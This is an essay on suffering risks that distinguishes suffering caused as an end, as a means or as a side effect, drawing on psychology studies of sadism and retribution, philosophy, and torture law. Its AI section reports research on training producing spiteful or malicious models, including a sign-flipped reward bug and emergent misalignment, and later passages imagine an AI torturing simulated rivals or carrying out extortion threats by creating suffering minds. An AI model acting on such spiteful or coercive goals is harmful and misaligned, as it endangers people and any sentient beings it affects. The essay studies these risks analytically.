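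In the second study, another 71 students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent. Before each round, both players set the strength of a blast of noise that the winner could inflict on the loser. The opponent always chose zero, so participants had nothing to retaliate for. When blasting took no extra work, sadism, psychopathy and narcissism all predicted how hard participants blasted. Other participants had to count letters in nonsense text before each blast. In that group, sadism correlated with how often people did the work (.40), while the correlations for the other dark traits ranged from −.04 to .22 and were not significant.

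Buckels and colleagues conclude that only sadists were willing to work to hurt an innocent person, but the evidence for "only" is thin. When the analysis included the other traits, the effect of sadism was marginal (p = .08), and the reported degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis used about 27 people.

Still, an agent that values suffering should be willing to give something up to cause it, and this study looked for that behaviour. The study can't show whether participants wanted the opponent to suffer or only enjoyed the power to make a stranger jump. We could separate the two motives by telling participants that the opponent was wearing earplugs.

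Evidence that a leader has Dark Triad traits is not in itself evidence that he wants suffering for its own sake. Buckels and colleagues describe psychopaths' aggression as largely instrumental. They expect narcissists to attack mainly when their ego is threatened, and Machiavellians only when the benefits justify the risk. A dictator with these traits could cause enormous suffering, but much of it would be a means to power or a side effect he didn't care about.

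Spite towards strangers seems to be uncommon, at least when people can also be kind. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) defines spite as harm that someone inflicts as an end in itself and at a loss to themselves. In the experiment, 346 people earned points that would become a cash bonus, then chose whether to spend some to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score. Each point spent changed that score by three points. About 66% of participants raised it, 25% left it alone and 8% lowered it.

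Watson and colleagues had predicted 10–40% from earlier experiments. They suspect that those experiments exaggerated spite, since many offered only a choice between harming somebody and doing nothing. Even 8% may be too high. Of the 16 spiteful participants who answered a question about what they had done, only nine correctly said that they had lowered the score. The others may have misunderstood the game or been embarrassed. But a friendly game between "partners" may encourage kindness, and some experiments with scarce resources or competition have found more spite.

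### Does retribution aim at suffering or at justice?

Macé and colleagues say that a general preference for causing others great harm is rare in humans, but a preference for punishing perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous. If the desire for retribution is a desire for suffering, it is probably the most common kind.

People often say they punish to deter crime. *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson 2002) tested whether this is their motive by looking for cases where punishing to deter and punishing people as they deserve would lead to different sentences. If the police catch every offender, a fine of $100 may be enough to deter. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be $1,000 to have the same expected cost. Someone who punishes to deter should therefore be harsher on crimes that are hard to detect, while someone who cares about what offenders deserve should look at how serious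 the offence was and whether there were excuses.

In three studies of 329 to 351 participants each, people sentenced offenders according to what they deserved. Sentences depended strongly on how serious the offence was and hardly at all on how likely it was to be detected or how common it was. In the third study, participants said they strongly preferred deterrence but then sentenced as if only desert mattered. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), reports that the likelihood of reoffending made no difference to sentences either. *On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found that people in nationally representative samples support laws based on deterrence in the abstract but reject their consequences.

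People give up nothing when they hand out imaginary sentences, so these studies can't show how much they would give up for retribution. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) used real money and a punishment that could not deter. In its game, a punisher and a bystander could each entrust five Swiss francs to a trustee. The money grew between two and six times, and the trustee returned 0%, 25% or 50% of it to one of them. The punisher then received another five francs and could spend any of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by two francs for each franc spent.

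The punishers were 111 men, who each played 54 of these games against different people. In "open" games, the trustee got a message saying whether he had been punished. In "hidden" games, he never found out, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he didn't know how much he had received in the first place. The punishers knew this because they had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing.

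Participants still punished unfair trustees in the hidden games. The trustee's fairness had a large effect on how much participants spent on punishment in open games (a standardised effect size of 0.99, where 0.8 is conventionally large) and a somewhat smaller one in hidden games (0.74). Participants also punished trustees who had cheated the bystander rather than them, though less.

Some of this might come from dislike of unequal payoffs, or from what Crockett and colleagues call spite, a wish to reduce others' payoffs regardless of how those people behaved. (Macé and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include revenge.) To check, Crockett and colleagues included games in which a computer chose how much the trustee returned. Punishers spent significantly less on hidden punishment in these games than when the trustee had chosen an equally unfair return.

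Afterwards, the punishers rated deterrence as a motive at 3.06 on a five-point scale and retribution at 1.75. Their retribution ratings were almost uncorrelated with how much hidden punishment they had inflicted (r = .017). If people are this bad at reporting retributive motives, or this reluctant to report them, we may learn little from surveys about how many people want wrongdoers to suffer.

Other explanations remain possible. According to *Does suffering suffice?*, many people, though not most, choose hidden punishment, and some of them may do so from a habit of protecting their reputation that persists when nobody is watching. The review *Punishment* suggests that punishment may work as a general deterrent, and cites a game in which people spent more on it when future partners would learn of their reputation for punishing. The quiz shows that Crockett's punishers knew the trustee wouldn't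 find out, but they may still have acted from habit, since people sometimes keep a habit they know is pointless.

It's also doubtful that the hidden punishers were paying to cause suffering. They paid to reduce the trustee's payment, but he had no way of knowing it had been reduced. He had a few francs less to spend, but he could hardly have felt punished. Crockett and colleagues define retribution as punishing in order to make norm violators suffer, but they found something closer to spite in Macé's sense, because the punishers wanted the trustee to be worse off whether or not he noticed.

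Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009) found that an offender's suffering alone is not enough to satisfy people who want revenge. They varied whether the suffering came from revenge or from fate, and whether the offender showed that he understood why it had happened. They measured satisfaction indirectly, by how readily aggressive words came to participants' minds. Participants seemed most satisfied when they had taken revenge themselves and the offender signalled that he understood why. They conclude that the underlying motive is to send the offender a message.

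People will pay for a punishment that sends no message, yet a message seems to be what makes revenge satisfying. Perhaps we want both the suffering and the message. To find out whether a particular punisher wants suffering for its own sake, we could ask whether they would accept a painless alternative in which the offender fully understood the wrong and made up for it. If they would, they wanted the suffering only as a means to acknowledgement, so it is agential on the ends-and-means reading but not on the ends-only reading.

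Someone who refuses the alternative thinks that justice requires the wrongdoer to suffer. Kant, whom Carlsmith and colleagues cite as the classic defender of desert, argued that punishment must never be merely a means to some other good. If, as this kind of retributivist believes, the offender must suffer to get what he deserves, then anyone who intends to give him what he deserves intends his suffering, by the reasoning Duff applies to the guillotine, and the suffering is agential on every reading.

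Even this retributivist wants something different from the sadist. If he thinks a crime deserves 10 units of suffering, he will object to 5, but he should also object to 20. He also has no reason to create new victims. But the limit depends on what he thinks people deserve, and Macé and colleagues point out that various belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment.

Group hatred need not have such a limit, since its victims don't have to have done anything. Macé and colleagues say that preferences for harming outsiders are more widespread than general spite and seem to have played a large role in genocides and war crimes. Buhler classifies the public torture of medieval Europe, ancient Rome and the Spanish Inquisition as tribal or retributive sadism. But public torture also frightens onlookers, and an army that wants a neighbour's land may not care what the neighbours feel as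 long as they leave. The suffering in atrocities against a hated group can therefore be an end, a means and a side effect, sometimes for the same perpetrator.

### Can someone who fully understands suffering want it?

There is a philosophical argument that nobody who fully understands another person's suffering can value it for its own sake, which would make a fully informed sadist impossible.

The argument starts with our own suffering. Every experience of suffering is unpleasant overall to a particular degree. To value an experience for its own sake, we must be able to feel positively about it while having it and attending to what it is like. But feeling positively about suffering would make the whole experience less unpleasant, so it would no longer be the experience we set out to value. Disliking suffering causes no such problem, because suffering already includes an aversion to itself.

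The argument then extends to other people. Most of us would say that a scientist who knows everything about colour but has never seen blue still doesn't understand something. If understanding an experience requires having something like it in mind, then a sadist fully understands his victim's agony only while he vividly feels a copy of it. Suppose the agony is 10 units unpleasant, and the sadist reproduces it exactly but adds 3 units of delight. His overall state is 7 units unpleasant, so he has misunderstood how bad the agony is.

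If the sadist's delight is a response to the victim's agony and not part of how he represents it, the delight doesn't seem to keep him from fully understanding it. A historian can grasp a prisoner's despair while enjoying her coffee. One could reply that feelings in a single unified mind always combine, and that if the sadist's delight stays separate from his sense of the pain, only part of his mind understands the pain. But by that reasoning, almost nobody in a good mood could fully understand suffering, not even a compassionate doctor having a pleasant day.

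Even if the argument succeeds, most of what we mean by sadism remains. A sadist doesn't need to understand suffering fully to want more of it, just as someone can crave fame with little idea of what it's like. Buckels and colleagues found that people with high sadism scores had less concern for others (r = −.56) and were slightly worse at taking others' perspectives (r = −.24), which fits the idea that sadists miss something, but also suggests that they can go on missing it. The argument doesn't affect agents who use suffering as a means, and it barely applies to a machine that has no feelings and pursues suffering as a target. At most, it gives us a reason to call the sadist's preference mistaken.

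### How agents come to want suffering without a plan

Buhler suggests that human sadism began with goals that merely involved suffering. Punishing people who wrong you makes others less likely to exploit you, and an agent that wants to punish, and to see the punishment work, will do so reliably. Wanting enemies to suffer may also have helped people defeat and intimidate them, and dominating those nearby may have helped people survive and reproduce. Over time, people came to want others to suffer for its own sake.

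Buhler doubts that animals want suffering for its own sake. A cat that plays with an injured bird probably doesn't, because it would have to understand that the bird suffers and value that suffering specifically. If so, human sadism needed only a small change of goal in a species that understands other minds. Buhler finds the secret torture of strangers harder to explain, since it doesn't intimidate anybody or improve the torturer's standing. He thinks it could come from motives that evolved in quite different circumstances.

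People already seem to want revenge even when it doesn't serve its function of deterrence. A review by Jackson and colleagues (2019), cited by both Macé and colleagues and Buhler, notes that people take revenge in economic games even when they know they won't meet the other player again. The review suggests that deterrence may be among the least important immediate motives for revenge.

Macé and colleagues worry that training could do something similar to AI systems. They describe four ways in which a system might acquire a spiteful goal:

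- **Commitment.** Others may give in more readily to an agent that they believe would accept large costs in a conflict, so training could favour agents that really are spiteful.
- **Direct reward.** Harming others may simply be a good way to score well in training.
- **Imitation.** A system that learns from human behaviour or preferences may pick up spite from people who retaliate when it doesn't benefit them.
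- **Faulty generalisation.** A system may carry what it learned in training into new situations in a harmful way, even if nothing in training rewarded spite.

To illustrate the direct route, suppose three agents have scores of 6, 7 and 8, and the first can either raise its own score by 1 or lower each rival's by 3. If the developers select agents by absolute score, they will favour the first agent if it raises its own score, because it then has 7 points instead of 6. If they keep only the highest scorer, the agent has to lower its rivals' scores, because 6 beats 4 and 5 but 7 doesn't beat 8. After many such rounds, the agent may come to want the others to do worse as an end in itself.

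Training may also fail to remove a harsh punishment that agents never use. Macé and colleagues imagine agents that all cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal for ever. While everyone cooperates, no one is punished, so training never penalises the agents for being willing to punish excessively. The first betrayal after training could then set off a punishment that no developer had seen.

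None of this shows that AI systems will become spiteful. Macé and colleagues note that networks may not learn goals that depend on other agents' preferences, and that we may be unable to predict what final goal emerges from the simpler motives a system picks up early in training. They mainly argue that spite can arise without anyone asking for it.

An agent could also come to want suffering for its own sake through a near miss, in which developers try to build a system that cares about suffering but a mistake makes it produce suffering instead. If someone reversed the sign of its goal, an AI that minimises suffering would become a sadist in Buhler's sense, whereas one that maximises paperclips would become harmless, or at least very different. The suffering minimiser would already know how to recognise suffering and what causes it, and after the reversal it would use that knowledge to produce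 suffering.

A small error of this kind happened at OpenAI in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, describes an early project that trained a language model to write text that people rated highly. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the term that kept the text close to natural language, so the output stayed fluent. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write only that, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. The error did not cause astronomical suffering, but it made the model systematically produce what its makers had most wanted to avoid.

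More recent work shows that a language model can start to sound malicious after training that doesn't mention malice. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user about them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would write the code, as well as how to write it. *Nature* published a version of this work in January 2026.

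In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside language models that corresponds to "evil" behaviour. Strengthening or weakening this pattern made a model more or less malicious. Training on some faulty data, such as wrong answers to maths problems, also shifted models towards "evil".

Both experiments mainly measured what the models wrote, which isn't enough to show that the models are sadistic. A model, like a novelist, can write a cruel character's words without having any lasting preference for suffering. Neither experiment tested whether a model would act to restore suffering that somebody had reduced. The experiments do show that training can produce malicious behaviour that the developers neither asked for nor put in the data.

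### Whose intention fixes the label?

Suppose developers try to build a compassionate AI but accidentally reverse a sign, and the system they release intentionally fills a galaxy with suffering. This s-risk is agential under DiGiovanni's definition, which requires only that "some intelligent being" cause the suffering intentionally. The AI is such a being, even though its developers did not intend the suffering.

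It seems right to classify suffering by the intentions of the agent that causes it, not those of whoever made the agent, because we already treat people this way. A murder isn't an accident just because evolution has no intentions and the murderer's parents, in most cases, never wanted a murder. It also doesn't matter that a sadist didn't choose his desires. If we went by the maker's intentions, whether a human sadist's crimes counted as agential would depend on his upbringing, and nearly every s-risk from AI would be incidental.

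If a sadist builds a simple machine that torments animals, the suffering is agential because the builder intends it, even though the machine intends nothing. Suffering is therefore agential if at least one agent in the causal chain intends it and brings it about in roughly the way that agent intended.

The difficult cases are systems that pursue suffering in some ways but may not count as agents. A chatbot that slips into a cruel character and encourages one user to hurt himself, then is kind to the next user, has no stable goal to which we could attribute the harm. If the developers didn't intend the harm either, it is incidental almost by default under DiGiovanni's rule. The same harm would become agential if later versions of the system kept to the character and planned ahead, even without any change in human intentions.

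The developers' state of mind still matters because they may have tested the system carelessly or released it despite knowing the risk. In the galaxy case, the suffering is agential because of what the AI wants, and it may also result from the developers' negligence.

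## Is suffering inflicted as a means agential or incidental?

An interrogator who tortures a prisoner to get a name doesn't want suffering for its own sake, as a sadist does, but he isn't indifferent to it either, because he expects the prisoner to keep quiet without it. This is instrumental cruelty, which means inflicting suffering because the suffering itself helps to achieve a further goal. The suffering is incidental on the ends-only reading, and agential on the foresight reading because the interrogator knows he is causing it. Only the ends-and-means reading requires us to ask whether the plan would fail if the prisoner didn't suffer.

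The answer often varies within a single practice. Slavery, animal testing and blood sports all involve some suffering that serves a purpose and some that is only a side effect.

### Torture

Suppose someone offered to make the interrogator's prisoner unable to feel pain or fear. The interrogator would refuse, because the prisoner would then have no reason to talk. But if someone offered him a truth drug that worked just as well, he would have no reason to prefer torture, because he needs the suffering only as a means of making the prisoner talk.

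A regime that tortures dissidents to frighten everyone else seems to intend their pain, even though its plan can succeed if the victims never give in. When it has no convincing way to fake the torture, it produces real pain so that people will hear about it. It chooses methods for how terrible they are, and would turn to worse ones if people stopped being afraid. Yet the narrow conception of an intended means, which also caused difficulty in the terror bomber case, implies that the regime doesn't intend the pain at all, because the plan depends on what other people believe, and a convincing film with actors might frighten them just as much.

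The difference between the interrogator and the regime could matter more with artificial minds. If engineers could cheaply build a program that seemed tormented but felt nothing, a regime would have little reason to inflict real torment. But if onlookers could check whether the program felt anything, only real torment would frighten them.

Instrumental cruelty should in principle stop once it has worked. But an interrogator often can't tell whether a prisoner has told him everything, and a regime that rules by fear has to keep people afraid. The suffering can therefore last a very long time without anyone wanting it for its own sake.

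### Slavery and forced work

DiGiovanni classes the suffering of slaves as generally incidental, but makes an exception for corporal punishment. This distinction is sensible, but the exception covers more than the punishments themselves. An owner has no use for his slaves' hunger, illness and exhaustion, but he relies on their fear of punishment, which is itself suffering and is largely what keeps them working between whippings. The same act can also cause either kind of suffering, depending on its purpose. If an owner sells a child to pay a debt, the mother's grief is a side effect, but if he sells the child to punish her, her grief is the means of punishment.

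DiGiovanni worries that future agents could force astronomical numbers of digital minds to do the computational work of an intergalactic civilisation. He thinks this risk depends on how hard it is to design minds that do the work with little or no suffering. If it is very easy, such an s-risk is unlikely by default, but if it is hard, some agents may have too little incentive to make the effort.

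This argument works best for suffering that is a side effect. If suffering is what motivates the minds to work, as with Greta the virtual butler, the engineers have to replace it with another motive, not just remove it. A civilisation that could build minds that enjoyed their work would have less use for punishment than one that copied unwilling humans.

Baumann includes a related possibility among his incidental risks. Evolution's use of pain suggests that learning might be more efficient with negative reward signals, and sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners (programs that learn by trial and error from rewards and penalties) might be able to suffer. A trainer who teaches with pain resembles an overseer who whips people to make them work, except that the overseer knows the whip works by hurting, while the trainer may only intend the penalty to change the program and have no view on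 whether the program feels it. In that case the suffering is incidental, as Baumann says. It would be harder to call it incidental if the trainer came to believe that the program learned *because* the penalty hurt, and increased the pain to speed up the learning.

### Experiments and simulations

Baumann and DiGiovanni both class harmful experiments as incidental, which is right for many but not all. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug damages the liver would get the same data from animals that felt nothing, so any pain the drug causes is a side effect. But a researcher testing a new painkiller needs animals in pain, since otherwise there would be nothing for the drug to relieve.

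A third researcher tests whether a drug has painful side effects. She only needs animals that *would* feel pain if the drug caused any, and she hopes that it won't. Her plan succeeds even if no animal suffers, so by Duff's test of failure she doesn't intend the suffering or use it as a means, even though she measures pain.

We might try to separate these cases by asking whether the researcher would refuse a perfect anaesthetic, one that removed the suffering and had no other direct effect. An ordinary anaesthetic is a worse test because a laboratory might refuse it without needing the pain. If it refuses because of the cost, it is in the same position as the farm owner, and if it refuses because the anaesthetic would spoil the results, the reason might be the drug's chemical effects. The researcher testing the painkiller would refuse the perfect anaesthetic, and the liver researcher wouldn't.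 The third researcher would refuse too, because it would hide the side effect she is looking for. In her case Duff's test is the better guide, since she would learn just as much if the drug turned out to be painless.

We can similarly ask whether people who run simulations for information would object if someone removed the suffering and changed nothing else directly. The answer depends on what they want to find out.

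If the simulators want to forecast a planet's climate and the model happens to include animals, the animals' pain contributes almost nothing to the answer. If they want to know how life will evolve, pain matters more, because animals that feel it avoid injury. The simulators would need either pain or an unfeeling mechanism with the same effect on behavior.

The clearest case is a simulation of somebody in distress. If an advanced AI wants to know what a rival would reveal under torture, it might torture a simulated copy of the rival. On the ends-and-means reading, this is agential because the suffering is the means of getting the information, as it is when an interrogator tortures a prisoner. Baumann's typology, however, puts information-gathering simulations under incidental risks.

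### Cruelty as entertainment

Baumann puts violent entertainment under incidental s-risks too, but spectators can enjoy the same fight for different reasons. If a bullfighting crowd enjoys only the display, as Buhler suggests, the bull's suffering is a side effect. Another spectator may want real danger, but that requires only that the fighters could die. Buhler also cites the psychologist Lucy Foulkes, who distinguishes enjoying someone's suffering from enjoying the domination that goes with it. A spectator who enjoys domination wants the victim to be helpless, and might be satisfied even if the victim felt no pain. Only a spectator who wants the victim to suffer makes the suffering agential on all three readings.

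The organiser's reasons can differ from the crowd's. If people buy tickets to see pain, the pain is how he makes his money, even if he finds it disgusting. If he uses goads that make a bull charge by hurting it, the pain is also a means, even when the crowd cares only about the matador's skill. On the ends-and-means reading, suffering in entertainment is therefore incidental only if neither the audience nor the organiser has a use for it.

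Future audiences could reveal their motives by what they were willing to pay. Suppose two shows looked identical, but viewers knew that only one had sentient characters. If nobody would pay more for the sentient version, its makers would choose whichever was cheaper to produce, and any suffering would result from saving money. If some people would pay more, there would be a market for suffering itself.

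### Where the three readings part

The table lists the verdicts on these cases when the agents know about the suffering, so every case is agential on the foresight reading. The last column shows which reading differs from the other two.

| Case | Ends-only | Ends-and-means | Foresight | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture for information | incidental | agential | agential | ends-only |
| Torture to terrorise a population | incidental | agential, unless a fake would do | agential | ends-only |
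| Slaves' hunger and exhaustion | incidental | incidental | agential | foresight |
| Whipping, and the fear of it | incidental | agential | agential | ends-only |
| Painkiller trial on animals in pain | incidental | agential | agential | ends-only |
| Liver test that happens to hurt | incidental | incidental | agential | foresight |
| Simulation run to see how a mind responds to torture | incidental | agential | agential | ends-only |
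| Simulation in which suffering doesn't affect the answer | incidental | incidental | agential | foresight |
| Fight watched only for the skill | incidental | incidental | agential | foresight |
| Fight watched because the victims suffer | agential | agential | agential | none |

Unlike the ends-only and foresight readings, the ends-and-means reading separates the whip from the hunger, but it can't classify slavery or animal testing as a whole. That limitation seems acceptable, because the interrogator, like the sadist, would try to restore the suffering if it fell, and the liver researcher wouldn't.

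### How the law defines torture

International law also defines torture partly by its purpose. Under Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture*, torture is the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental pain or suffering for such purposes as obtaining information or a confession, punishment, intimidation or coercion, or for any reason based on discrimination. It counts as torture only if a public official inflicts, instigates, consents to or acquiesces in it.

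The definition requires the torturer to inflict pain both intentionally and for certain purposes. These include getting information, coercing and intimidating, for which pain is a means. Instrumental cruelty, which the ends-only reading leaves out, is therefore the central case of torture in law. An official who hurts a prisoner purely for enjoyment fits the definition less easily, because pleasure isn't a listed purpose. However, the words "such purposes as" suggest that the list gives examples, and the clause on discrimination covers much cruelty that comes from group hatred.

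Article 1 also excludes pain "arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions". "Incidental" has a different meaning here than in the s-risk literature. A prisoner's boredom and loneliness may be side effects of keeping him away from the public, but a judge may also imprison him partly so that he suffers hardship. In the second case the state intends the hardship, yet the exclusion can still apply if the sanction is lawful. The exclusion therefore depends on what the law permits, and it would badly weaken the definition if a state could make any punishment lawful by passing a statute.

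Article 1 leaves room for wider definitions of torture, since it does not affect any other international instrument or national law of wider application. The UN Committee Against Torture (2008) writes in *General Comment No. 2* that broader national definitions serve the Convention's aims if they at least meet its standards. The Convention's full title also covers "other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment", so cruelty is not acceptable just because it falls outside the definition of torture.

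An actor's purpose is difficult to determine, particularly when the actor is a state. The Committee says that investigators should determine intent and purpose objectively from the circumstances, rather than through a subjective inquiry into the perpetrators' motivations. It also says that they must establish the responsibility of both the direct perpetrators and people in the chain of command. Bagchi, in *Intention, Torture, and the Concept of State Crime*, finds that intent remains ambiguous despite almost universal agreement that torture requires it. She proposes judging a state's intent by the apparent reasons for its actions, and says that the motives of particular officials are not directly relevant.

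Bagchi's approach would help with s-risks, since the agents most likely to cause them are large organisations or machines. In a prison, one guard might enjoy hurting people while another only obeys orders, the commander wants names and the minister wants a frightened population. Instead of adding up their motives, we can look at the practice. If the pain stops when a prisoner gives names, that suggests the purpose is interrogation. If the prison releases its victims with visible injuries, the injuries are probably meant to be seen.

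Lawyers have found the line workable, but the definition of intent still matters. United States law requires that a torturer specifically intend to inflict severe pain. If courts took that to mean wanting the pain for its own sake, an interrogator could argue that he wanted only the information, and almost nobody would be guilty of torture. Under the ends-only reading of "agential", he could likewise argue that the suffering he inflicted was incidental.

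The law's purpose test also serves a different function from a classification of s-risks. The Convention identifies a wrong so serious that states must prevent it, partly by its severity and official involvement. It can therefore leave a cruel but purposeless practice to other rules, whereas a classification of s-risks has to assign that practice to a category.

### Hostile and instrumental aggression

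Psychologists draw a similar distinction between suffering as an end and suffering as a means. In the traditional account, hostile aggression is angry, impulsive and ultimately aimed at harming the victim, while instrumental aggression is a planned way of getting something else. Many researchers now use the terms "reactive" and "proactive", with slightly different emphases.

In *Is It Time to "Pull the Plug" on the Hostile Versus Instrumental Aggression Dichotomy?*, Bushman and Anderson (2001) argued for abandoning the distinction. They accepted that it had been useful to early theories and still captured important features of aggression in other animals. But they thought it couldn't deal with aggressive acts that have several motives, and that it confuses what an aggressor wants with whether he acts automatically or with deliberate control.

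*Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) sets out a replacement for the distinction between hostile and instrumental aggression. On this account, all aggression has harm as a *proximate*, or immediate, goal, but acts differ in their *ultimate* goals. A robber and a man who starts a fight both intend to harm their victims, but the robber usually does it for profit and the other man for the harm itself. Anderson and Bushman don't count accidental harm as aggression. They also exclude the pain of dental treatment, because the dentist doesn't believe that the patient wants to avoid the treatment.

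Their argument is therefore a much bigger problem for the ends-only reading than for the ends-and-means reading. It blurs the distinction between wanting harm for itself and wanting it as a means to something else, but it keeps the one between intended and unintended harm, which it needs to define aggression.

Habits are harder to accommodate. In a handbook chapter also called *Human Aggression*, Anderson and Huesmann (2003) write that people who often use aggression to get what they want may come to do so automatically, so that instrumental aggression becomes impulsive. Simply Psychology's *Instrumental Aggression* describes a child who learns to take toys by force and may keep using force for a while after it stops working, because he associates force with getting toys.

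Suppose an overseer keeps whipping slaves out of habit when it no longer makes them work harder. Their pain doesn't fit well as an end, a means or a side effect, since he doesn't want it for itself, it no longer gets him anything, and it doesn't result from some other project. On the foresight reading it is agential, since he knows he is hurting people. On the other two readings, the answer depends on what he would do if someone pointed out that the whipping achieved nothing. If he stopped, he had been mistakenly treating pain as a means. If he continued, and resumed the whipping after someone had made him stop, it would be reasonable to say that he now wanted it.

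An institution can behave like this too, with the added difficulty that the people who knew the original purpose may be dead. This would be a serious problem if someone built a system of punishment into machines that run for millions of years.

Some researchers agree that the line between hostile and instrumental aggression is hard to draw, but think that nearly all aggression is instrumental. The blog post *All aggression is instrumental* (2017) argues that snapping at someone in anger can serve several goals, such as repairing one's pride after a slight. Anderson and Bushman describe a similar idea from social interaction theory, that even hostile aggression might have a rational goal, such as punishing a provocateur to prevent more provocation. *The Dark Side of High Self-Esteem* (Baumeister, Smart and Boden, 1996) seems to take the opposite view. This review found that only a minority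 of human violence can be understood as rational, instrumental behaviour aimed at material rewards, and that violence most commonly results when somebody disputes an aggressor's very favourable view of himself.

The two positions mostly disagree about what counts as a goal. Much revenge is instrumental if protecting one's pride counts, but most of it isn't if only things like money and land do. Depending on the definition, the ends-only reading could cover a substantial share of human cruelty or hardly any of it. The ends-and-means reading covers the same cases either way.

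Other researchers defend the distinction or something close to it. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* argues that sorting aggression by motive is particularly informative because motives point to possible treatments. *The Short-Term Influence of Sibling Proactive and Reactive Aggression* links proactive aggression in young people to popularity and leadership, and reactive aggression to peer rejection and trouble controlling impulses. *Maladaptive Aggression* reports that the types overlap but differ in their physiology and in the brain circuits involved. Shortly before Bushman and Anderson's paper, McCauley (2000) wrote in *Some Things Psychologists Think They Know About Aggression and Violence* that the distinction was crucial, and essential for teaching students about genocide.

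These findings show that there are two kinds of motive, without showing that people divide into two kinds. *Are Proactive and Reactive Aggression Meaningful Distinctions in Adolescents?* cites support from factor analysis, which looks for groups of questionnaire answers that go together. Two such groups could appear even if most aggressive teenagers scored fairly high on both. *Distinctiveness of Reactive and Proactive Aggression from a Variable- and Person-based Approach* reports that some researchers argue that different correlates needn't mean different groups of aggressive individuals. For s-risks, this is a reason to classify an agent's treatment of particular victims rather than the agent as a whole, since the same agent may inflict suffering both as an end and as a means.

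### Would a scale be better than two boxes?

Anderson and Huesmann recommend describing each aggressive act along four dimensions: how much anger it involves, how automatic it is, how far its main goal is to harm the victim rather than benefit the aggressor, and how far the aggressor considered the consequences. This approach seems to have gained ground. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that researchers dispute strictly sorting aggression into two types because one person can show both. *A tool for investigating the differential functions of aggressive behavior* reports a criticism by Howard that also favours more than one dimension. He argues that the reactive–proactive distinction conflates what attracts or repels aggressors with how much self-control they have.

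Only the dimension about goals bears directly on the intent criterion. We could turn it into a scale by asking what share of a plan's value to the agent would be lost without the suffering and everything that depends on it.

Suppose an overseer values his slaves' work at 10 and his enjoyment of hurting them at another 2. Without the pain and fear, their work would be worth only 6 to him. The value of his plan would fall from 12 to 6, so half of it depends on suffering, 4 as a means and 2 as an end. This split describes him better than either "agential" or "incidental" does. It also predicts his behaviour. He would switch to a painless method only if the work were then worth more than 12 to him, since it would have to make up for the lost enjoyment too.

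A single number can mislead, however. The plan of the agent in the earlier example that valued each unit of suffering would fall in value from 15 to 10, a loss of only a third. The scale would therefore rank this agent below the overseer, although the agent would want more than 5 to switch to a painless method and the overseer only a little more than 2. An agent that used suffering purely as a means could score 100% and still switch for almost nothing. We need two numbers, one for suffering as a means and one for suffering as an end, just as many psychologists treat proactive and reactive aggression as separate dimensions that can both be high in one person.

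Replacing the categories with a scale would also obscure the difference between zero and a small positive score. An agent whose plan depends even slightly on suffering has some reason to restore it when it falls, while an agent whose plan doesn't depend on it has none. Scores of 0% and 1% look almost the same, but the two agents would respond differently if somebody quietly reduced the suffering. An agent at 1% wouldn't put much effort into restoring it, though, so the size of the score matters too.

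It therefore seems best to use the ends-and-means reading to decide whether suffering is agential, and the two numbers to describe how strongly an agent is attached to it. We will know the numbers much less often than we can apply the reading. We can often tell whether a plan would need its victims to suffer by thinking about how it would work, as with the painkiller trial. To say how much of the plan's value depends on the suffering, we would have to know what the agent's other options are worth to it, and for agents that don't exist yet we can only guess.

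## How should threats that are carried out be classed?

An interrogator who hurts a prisoner may still get a name out of him, but someone who carries out a failed threat can no longer get what he was after. Suppose an AI threatens to create a vast number of minds in agony unless a more compassionate rival hands over some resources, and the rival refuses. Creating the minds would now take resources and gain the AI nothing, yet it may still create them.

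Baumann and DiGiovanni both class suffering from carried-out threats as agential. This seems right but is hard to justify. The AI doesn't want suffering for its own sake, so the suffering is incidental on the ends-only reading. On the ends-and-means reading, it would have to be a means to something, but the rival has already refused the AI's demand. "Side effect" fits no better, because the AI has no other project that could produce the suffering as a by-product.

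### When a threat pays

Suppose the target's compliance is worth 10 to the threatener. If the target refuses, the threatener pays 2 to carry out the threat, which causes 100 units of suffering. The threatener doesn't care about suffering either way, and the target yields with probability p. The threat is then worth

10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2

to the threatener, and the expected suffering is 100(1 − p).

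| Chance that the target yields | Value to the threatener | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 80 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 90 |

The threatener gains on average whenever p exceeds 1/6. At p = 0.2 the average gain is small but still positive, although four threats in five fail and end in suffering. The break-even point depends on how much the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, relative to the prize. If that loss were only 0.1, as it might be for an AI that could easily create suffering minds, the threatener would gain on average as long as the target yielded about one time in a hundred.

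Since the suffering doesn't enter the threatener's calculation, the threatener has no reason of its own to keep it small. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling remarks that a threat can't be too large to deter, because a threat that succeeds is never carried out. Its size is a drawback only if it makes the threat hard to believe. Suppose that threatening 1,000 units of suffering instead of 100 takes no more resources and raises p from 0.8 to 0.9. The threat's value to the threatener rises from 7.6 to 8.8, but the expected suffering rises from 20 to 100, because the threat fails half as often but causes ten times as much suffering when it does.

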